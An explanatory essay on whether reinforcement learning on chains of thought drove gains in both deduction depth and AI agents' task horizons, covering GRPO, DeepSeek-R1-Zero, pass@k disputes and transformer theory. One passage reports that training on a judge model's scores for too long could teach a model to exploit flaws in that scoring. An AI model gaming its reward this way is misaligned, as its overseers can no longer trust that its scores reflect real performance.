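# Did reinforcement-learned chain-of-thought cause the gains in both deduction depth and AI task horizons?

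## The two measures and the claim that one cause moved both

A large language model begins as a base model, a network pretrained to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Developers then train it further. Since late 2024, much of that further training has been outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and earns a reward if the final answer is right, regardless of the steps. A model that has learned in this way to think at length before answering is called a reasoning model. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

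Over roughly the same period, models became able to follow longer chains of deduction and, as agents operating a computer, to finish tasks that take people longer. The two improvements look related, and training models to reason through reinforcement learning may have caused both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to making this claim. It reports a speed-up on three of four measures of progress and names reasoning models as the apparent driver. Whether the claim holds depends on what the two measures record and on how much the new training is taken to include.

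### Deduction depth

Deduction depth is the number of inference steps a solver must chain together to reach a conclusion, with each step using earlier results. For example, a solver might be told that a parcel weighs 30 kilograms and is going to Glasgow, and then be given four rules.

1. If a parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, it is heavy.
2. If a parcel is heavy, it travels by road.
3. If a parcel travels by road and is going to Glasgow, it passes through the Carlisle depot.
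4. If a parcel passes through the Carlisle depot, staff there scan it.

Suppose a problem asks whether staff scan a parcel. The parcel is heavy, so it travels by road. Given where it is going, it therefore passes through Carlisle, so staff scan it. Each step depends on the one before it, and the deduction depth is four. Adding a hundred more parcels, each with its own one-step question, would lengthen the problem without increasing its depth.

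*ReEfBench* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, defines the depth of a statement as the smallest number of inference steps needed to derive it, so a longer proof of the same statement doesn't increase its depth. Questions with the answer "no" have no proof to count, so they need another rule. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses a search that starts from the facts and adds one layer of new conclusions at a time. The depth is the layer at which the statement appears or, if it never does, the layer at which the search runs out of new conclusions. A solver has to go through all four layers to be sure that nothing sends the parcel by air.

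Tests graded by depth go back to RuleTaker and ProofWriter, two collections of facts and rules in plain English. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) point out in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* that ProofWriter stopped at five steps. Their benchmark, ProLong, goes to 22 and uses the logic programming language Prolog, so that wording and general knowledge cannot interfere. A program builds each problem backwards. It picks a conclusion, writes a rule that would yield it, then writes rules that would yield that rule's conditions, until it reaches the chosen depth and only facts remain. It then alters a fact to make an unprovable version of the problem, and shuffles the lines. There are 100 of these pairs at every even depth from 0 to 22, or 2,400 questions in all, and guessing scores 50%. The result is a curve of accuracy against depth.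 Most of the eight reasoning models in the study scored near 50% beyond depth 10, while the best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20.

Depth is hard to vary without also varying length. In a branching proof, the number of premises grows roughly as m^d, where d is the depth and m is the number of branches at each step, so a proof with two branches and a depth of ten has about a thousand premises. ProLong's median problem grows from 133 tokens (word fragments) at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, and a model might fail the deep problems because it cannot find the right line. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote a second set, in which questions of different depths use the same text of about 2,600 tokens. The average accuracy of four open models still fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. But the same models had scored 99% on depth-0 questions in short texts, so length also lowers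 accuracy.

Older tests have more of these confounds. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) lists vocabulary, sentence complexity, world knowledge and distracting content among the things that vary along with depth, and *QMFOL* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to change depth while holding a problem's width fixed. *seqBench* (2025) has separate controls for depth, backtracking and irrelevant facts. Its "depth" counts actions, such as fetching a key for a locked door, so it is related to deduction depth but not quite the same. Accuracy on seqBench fell exponentially past a depth that differed from model to model.

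### Time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is how long people take to complete the tasks that the agent finishes with a given probability, 50% unless stated otherwise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as choosing which of four files probably holds a password, and the longest take many hours. A program scores each task.

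Skilled professionals then attempted the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times: if three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, it is a 60-minute task. Where no usable human time existed, researchers estimated one. Each AI agent made about eight runs at each task, and METR marked every run a success or a failure. Last comes a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, which relates an agent's success to the logarithm of human time. It can be written

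$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the task's human time, and the fit chooses h and β for each model. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

Suppose the fit gives h = 60 minutes and β = 1. The agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task, and 20% on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes and its 50% horizon is one hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated similar horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with about 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%.

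A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also does not count a set of separable jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Deduction depth excludes padding in much the same way, which is one reason to suspect that the two measures have something in common.

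METR always tests a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs its actions. The standard scaffold in the 2025 study supplied little beyond Python and command-line access. Kwa and colleagues used a slightly different one for o1-preview and o1 because these models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. This counts slightly against the idea that reasoning training by itself makes good agents.

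The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's later set of 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and o1's is 39, so a modest gain in ability around the time reasoning models appeared could look like a large multiple. The human times are uncertain too. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single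 model's figure.

METR ran short of long tasks for testing the newest models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that these models fail relatively few of the tasks, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

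### From o1-preview to the reasoning models of 2025

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1-preview as the product of large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of problems and the full o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose with both more training and more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a problem. The announcement describes no training with tools. Seven months later, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini. For o3, it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking by another order of magnitude. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools, such as web search and Python, during a chain of thought. Because o3 combined more reinforcement learning,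 longer thinking and training with tools, comparing it with o1 can't separate their effects. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the whole period, in which inference compute, reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all grew within a few months.

### A narrow version and a broad version

The narrow version of the claim is that reinforcement learning on self-contained problems, such as mathematics and short programs, caused both gains. This would be striking if true, because a model that had only practised problems it could solve in one sitting would have become better at tasks like tracing a bug through an unfamiliar code base, where each repair exposes another fault.

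The broad version is that outcome-based reinforcement learning of any kind, including on agent tasks, caused the gains. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that developers' use of outcome-based reinforcement learning to make models more agentic could explain the growth of horizons since 2024. A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* separates the training from the long chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as o1 on software tasks without thinking at length before answering, and the commenter suspects that reinforcement learning was the reason. If so, this supports the broad version but not the narrow one.

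The broad version can be true by definition. Agent-specific training uses tasks in which the model works with tools over many turns and sees the results, and METR's longer tasks are of the same kind, with a program to score them at the end. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar tasks and its horizon grows, this counts as a success for the broad version, even though it shows only that practice at agent tasks improved performance on agent tasks. The model's deduction may have improved in the same months because of separate training on mathematics. Both gains would then fit the broad version, even if neither kind of training contributed to the other gain.

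So the broad version of the claim needs some possible result that would count against it. One would be agent training that lengthens task horizons but leaves deduction depth unchanged, because the two gains would then share only a training method, not an effect of that training. Another would be task horizons that grow just as fast in models trained without outcome-based reinforcement learning.

### Common causes, one-sided causes and rivals

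A common cause affects both measures. Training might improve each one separately, or it might deepen deduction, which then lets an agent complete longer tasks. In either case, both gains should be smaller without the training.

Scaffolding is the clearest example of a cause that acts on only one measure. A better way of editing files or keeping notes can lengthen a time horizon, but it can't help on a test like ProLong, where the model reads a problem and returns an answer. If scaffolds explain most of the growth in horizons, the two gains coincided but had different main causes. Agent-specific training probably also acts mostly on horizons, though hours of debugging involve plenty of inference and might deepen deduction too. This training is a rival explanation to the narrow claim but part of the cause in the broad one, so a jump in horizon after agent training can count against the narrow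 claim and for the broad one.

Better pretraining could also have caused both gains. A larger base model, or one trained on better data, might sustain longer deductions and make fewer mistakes as an agent, and the gains would then be wrongly attributed to reinforcement learning. A correlation between the two measures across models cannot settle this, because both explanations predict it. Pretraining looks like a weak explanation for the step from GPT-4o to o1, since Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to reasoning training and says they did not take a lot more training compute. The cause of later gains is less clear because, by August 2025, developers had both greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, as ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5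 (and 2025 so far)*.

Both measures also use problems with answers a program can check, the kind for which outcome-based reinforcement learning can assign rewards. Epoch AI observes that the measures on which it found a speed-up lean towards programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted. The training could have caused both gains and still do much less for work that is hard to grade.

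### What the claim predicts

If reinforcement learning on chains of thought moved both measures, four things should follow.

- **Both measures speed up together**, at about the time reasoning models arrive. This is a cheap prediction, since better pretraining could produce the same pattern. It is also hard to test finely: in the discussion under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a reader with long experience of such fits warns that the location of a bend in a trend line is not robust.
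- **Reasoning training on a fixed base model raises both.** Here pretraining cannot be the explanation, because it is the same before and after. To support the narrow version, the added training must contain only self-contained problems, and the scaffold must stay the same.
- **Limiting thought lowers both.** If the chain of thought does the work, a model that has to stop thinking early should manage shallower deductions and shorter tasks. A drop would show that the model relies on its chain of thought. It would not show that reinforcement learning put the ability there, since a model without that training may also do better when it writes out its steps.
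- **Larger doses give larger gains**, on both measures. In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy climbs with the logarithm of compute, so the thing to look for is a further gain with each tenfold increase and not a tenfold gain. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a great scale-up of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress turned out somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. That counts against a steep response to dose, but a shallow one could still fit.

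## How reinforcement learning trains a chain of thought

In both versions of the claim, the gains come from outcome-based reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The answer affects how much of the gains we should attribute to pretraining, and how much further the same training could increase deduction depth and task horizons.

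### One training step

A widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same problem, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

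1. The model writes several complete answers to one problem, each with its own chain of thought. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in the other answers less probable.

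For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

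The update then increases this quantity, averaged over many problems:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits how far one update can go. With ε = 0.2, for example, making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

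Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless or mistaken step in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the good steps around it. Wrong answers to the same problem help distinguish the good steps from the bad, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) explain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Suppose a habit, such as substituting the solution back into the equation, occurs in both of the correct answers above and in three of the six wrong ones. The two advantages of 1.73 outweigh the three of −0.58, so the habit becomes more common. If a habit occurs in one correct answer and three wrong ones, the advantages cancel out. Rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method that discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones, would reinforce both habits.

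GRPO also depends on the model already getting some answers right. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers includes a correct one only about 1.6% of the time, so most of the computation used on that problem does not improve the model.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero in one of the best-documented large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the run. It started from the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required layout, which put the reasoning before the answer. Each step used 32 problems with 16 answers apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so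 the model wrote more than five million answers. Because the problems were self-contained, the run is a good example of the training that, according to the narrow version of the claim, caused the gains.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam OpenAI had also used to test o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average response also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. For the first 8,200 steps, Guo and colleagues cut responses off at 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the limit, both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had probably been stopping the model from finishing some problems, so part of the total gain came from allowing longer responses.

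However, answers can get longer without the reasoning getting better. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution to the training update by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2025) warns that this averaging can favour long responses. Guo and colleagues write their formula without the division, so this bias may not have affected R1-Zero.

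The model also began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, although the reinforcement learning included no worked examples of this and did not directly reward it. An intermediate version was partway through squaring both sides of an equation when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started to re-evaluate the problem from the beginning. Its use of the word "wait" in such passages rose suddenly at one stage of training. Given how GRPO works, the simplest explanation is that answers that included checks were right more often.

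The model must have checked its work at least occasionally before GRPO reinforced the habit, because GRPO can only reinforce what a model writes. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation unlock it.

### The case that the ability was already there

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, then

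$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts (pass@1) has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) and a 92% chance in 256 (pass@256). A high pass@k at large k therefore shows that the model can solve the problem, even if it rarely does.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, on a test with two problems, the base model might solve the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training might then raise the first rate to 90% and reduce the second to zero.

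| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 93% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Across tests of mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models generally did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1%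 to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell throughout training.

With enough attempts, a model will guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought for the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25. Guessing is hardly possible in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed there too. They also found that the base model already assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, but checked only two AIME problems.

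By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's chains of thought, scored higher than its base model at every k. So the test can detect when training produces a wider range of solutions, and reinforcement learning mostly did not produce one. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported a similar result, in which reinforcement learning improved the majority vote among a model's answers but not its pass@k.

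Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. They suggested that larger runs and interaction with an environment over many turns might. Their models were far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

### Longer training and composed skills

A falling average pass@256 can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) takes the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts and retests them during training. An appreciable fraction became solvable, while the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems. But the base model may already have had some chance of solving the newly solved problems, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

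Abdulsalam and colleagues summarize ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as making the stronger claim that long enough training can let a model solve some problems that its base model does not solve even with extensive sampling.

Abdulsalam and colleagues' own experiment suggests why the length of training might matter. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up system for rewriting strings of letters, with simple rules such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and it earned a reward only if that letter was correct. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, whereas the model after reinforcement learning could solve problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, such as going straight from "bae"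 to "a". These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the simple steps at around 12,500, so a short run would have missed them. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off.

The experiment makes the hard problems hard by limiting answers to 256 tokens, which is too few for a solution that uses only the simple rules. The trained model found valid ways to fit the same reasoning into less space. This can reasonably be called a new skill, and it would help any model that works within a token limit, but it isn't the ability to follow a longer chain of deductions.

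Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing depth in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, 25 functions that each change a string of characters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, and the model never saw their definitions after this first stage. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, either on single functions or on pairs in which the output of one is the input of the next. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the reinforcement learning stage.

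Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on chains of three or more stayed near zero. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs never got above 2.6% on chains of three. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies missed such gains because they used problems that base models could already solve given enough attempts, which left little for the training to add.

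The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model solved 35% of unseen three-step Countdown problems without practising any multi-step ones, but only if it had already learned the game's basic operations.

### What later experiments add

Later work has found that teaching a model to combine skills through reinforcement learning depends on first showing it worked examples that combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model first saw worked examples of two-part arithmetic problems, and reinforcement learning extended this skill to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, the same training brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone.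 A warm-up on composed examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and half as much reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning improves performance at several depths when it follows worked examples of composed problems.

Select and Improve describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the models had different success rates at the start of training. Yuan's model probably solved a few of the two-function problems before training on them, which would be enough for GRPO to compare right and wrong answers. If a model never composes two skills correctly, GRPO has no correct answers to reinforce.

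The choice of training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues argue that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) supplies one by joining pairs of ordinary mathematics problems, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. On unseen chains of three problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 74% after this training and 46% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the Countdown task and found that models learned shallow, balanced combinations before deep, lopsided ones, and that some lopsided structures remained fragile even when the depth was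 the same.

A different experiment suggests that part of the dispute is about definitions. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Wang and colleagues explain this by the way the success rates of individual steps multiply. If each of five independent steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the chain succeeds 16.8% of the time. The steps are the same but more reliable, and the model can now sometimes solve a problem that looked impossible. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether a model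 that succeeds 0.24% of the time already counts as having it.

Training on single steps helped Wang's models with longer chains but did not help Yuan's. Wang's models may already have been able to chain operations, and failed mainly because they made mistakes within individual operations. In Yuan's experiment, many errors came from ignoring or misunderstanding how the functions were combined, and these became much rarer after training on pairs of functions. The two results are compatible if reinforcement learning can fix either weakness when the training problems expose it.

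Studies of models' internals mostly suggest that training amplifies abilities the base model already has. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracks features (patterns of internal activity) that seem to play a role in reasoning. Training strengthened many features that the base model already had, but 13 rose from near zero. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but barely changes how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. This finding is narrow because a model could learn to combine steps in new ways without changing how it represents such errors.

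Evidence that reinforcement learning produces entirely new methods is weaker. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to combine coding skills they had rarely combined before, but still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. OMEGA reports similar results for mathematics. Both tests date from 2025, so they are poor evidence about the limits of stronger models released since then.

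On balance, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing skills more reliable. They also suggest that it can teach the model to combine those skills in longer chains than it has practised, if the training problems require combining skills and the model sometimes succeeds when training begins.

### What the dispute means for depth and time horizons

Deduction tests and time horizons both measure how often an attempt succeeds, so they are much closer to pass@1 than to pass@256. Even Yue and colleagues find that training raises pass@1. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise both measures even if the base model could already produce every solution. For example, an agent that fixes a bug once in 200 attempts has the ability in some sense, but METR would score it as failing the task.

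Greater reliability also helps more on longer problems. A five-step proof or repair fails if any step has an uncorrected error, so the arithmetic in Wang and colleagues' example applies to both. When errors are rare, halving the error rate of each step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete with the same chance of success. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and an agent can often notice a failed command and try again.

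The two sides differ on how much each stage of training contributed to the gains and how long the gains can last. If reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning the base model can already produce, the base model sets the limit. Pretraining then accounts for a large share of both gains, and reinforcement learning should help less and less as pass@1 approaches that limit. If reinforcement learning can instead combine known skills into longer chains, it can raise the limit without a better base model.

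But composition doesn't automatically support the narrow version. The transfer to Countdown worked only when the model already had the basic operations. For an agent, these would include running commands and interpreting error messages, which o1 seemed to do poorly in METR's tests. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also helps with the individual skills, but that training on the individual skills may not be enough for a model to combine them. It infers that tool-using agents need practice on whole workflows, in which the result of one call determines the next. This would favour the broad version, although the inference is based on an analogy rather than a test of agents.

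Training may also hurt agents that make many attempts and keep the best. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that these agents rely on solutions the model finds only occasionally, and that ordinary training can eliminate these solutions while pass@1 improves. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics tests.

### More reinforcement learning

Academic studies have found regular gains from more training, as OpenAI did with o1. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) among studies in which results improve regularly with model size, data and compute. They point out that such studies mainly vary the amount of training and have little control over how much reasoning each problem needs. In their own experiments with artificial logic problems, the training needed grew as a power of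 the proof's depth, and they found no depth at which training stopped working.

More compute does not always help much. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, reinforcement learning without a warm-up remained below 3% even with twice as many tokens, because correct answers were too rare to learn from. Gains can also shrink after a lot of training. The last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, included further reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, but the model's AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gains in mathematics and programming to the large amount of reasoning training in earlier stages.

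The reward can also limit how long reinforcement learning can usefully run. For general requests with no answer to check, Guo and colleagues scored responses with a second model, and found that training on these scores for too many steps could teach the first model to exploit flaws in the scoring. They used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, whereas R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on problems whose answers could be checked with rules. Reinforcement learning is therefore easiest to scale up in mathematics, programming and logic.

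## What trained reasoning does to the depth of deduction

A program can generate logic problems with proofs as deep as a researcher wants, which makes them useful for both studying deduction depth and training models with reinforcement learning. Several groups have used such problems to test directly whether reinforcement learning lets a model follow longer deductions. They found that it does in small models, provided that some of the problems are easy enough to start with. This is some of the best evidence for the narrow version's claim about depth. The way language models compute explains part of this result.

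### Why written steps help

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers in sequence. Each layer can draw on many earlier tokens at once, but it can use only what the layers below it have already computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces a token. Once the model has written a token, it can read it on the next pass through the layers, so writing down an intermediate result lets later operations build on it.

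Suppose a problem asks for the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of shuffles. A model that answers at once has to combine all the shuffles within its layers, but if it writes down the order after each shuffle, it only has to carry out one at a time and can continue until it runs out of room to write.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision and answers at once can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, roughly by working out one gate at a time and writing down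 each value. The cup problem lies outside AC⁰, so no fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length without written steps, but a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list is enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much a model gains from different amounts of writing. Leaving out logarithmic factors, part of their main result is

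$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \text{TIME}(t^2 + n^2)$$

Here n is the length of the input. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set that a transformer can solve by writing about t steps. The left half means that a transformer can imitate the machine by writing about one token per machine step. The right half limits how much the written steps can add.

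| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Also anything a finite-state machine can track, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For a problem of 1,000 tokens, log n is around ten, so the theory gives little reason to expect a few words of reasoning before the answer to help much.

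These results apply to deduction. If every rule has a single condition, checking whether a conclusion follows is the same problem as checking whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal show that n² written steps are enough to solve it. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, a transformer that answers at once cannot solve it for networks of every size. Rules with several conditions, such as the one that sends a parcel through Carlisle if it travels by road and is going to Glasgow, make the problem harder, but a polynomial number of written steps is still enough. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 survey, reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them within a class of fixed-depth circuits, while an unlimited chain of thought lets them simulate any Turing machine.

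However, the proofs show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal construct the weights by hand for a somewhat idealized transformer, and training may never produce anything like them. The guarantees can also be impractical, since n² is a million tokens for a 1,000-token problem. The negative results concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large network may well manage a deduction of four or even twenty steps without writing out any of them.

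The theory applies equally to GPT-4o and o1, because both can write out their steps. It explains why a chain of thought helps with deep deductions, but not why reinforcement learning would make the chain of thought more useful. To make it more useful, the training has to teach a model to write enough steps and get them right.

### Learning to use written steps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of them, including a version of the cup problem, seem to need serial computation. On these, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models with a chain of thought needed only a few layers. The fourth task, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. As the theory predicts, the chain of thought helped most on the first three tasks.

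*Beyond Memorization* (2025) tests whether a model can learn to use written steps without being shown any. Each problem gives ten successive states of a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A hidden rule sets a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two nearest neighbours on each side. The model has to infer the rule and predict the row one to four states ahead. The test rules do not occur in training.

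A four-layer transformer that answered directly scored 95% when predicting one step ahead, 40% for two steps and less than 25% for three or four. More layers helped with three steps, but predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers. The researchers then took a model that could predict one step ahead, let it write tokens before answering, and trained it with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem. The reward depended only on how much of the final row was right. This model succeeded at three steps, whereas one that received ordinary fine-tuning without the extra tokens failed. Training models to write out the intermediate rows worked better still, giving accuracy above 90% for up to four steps.

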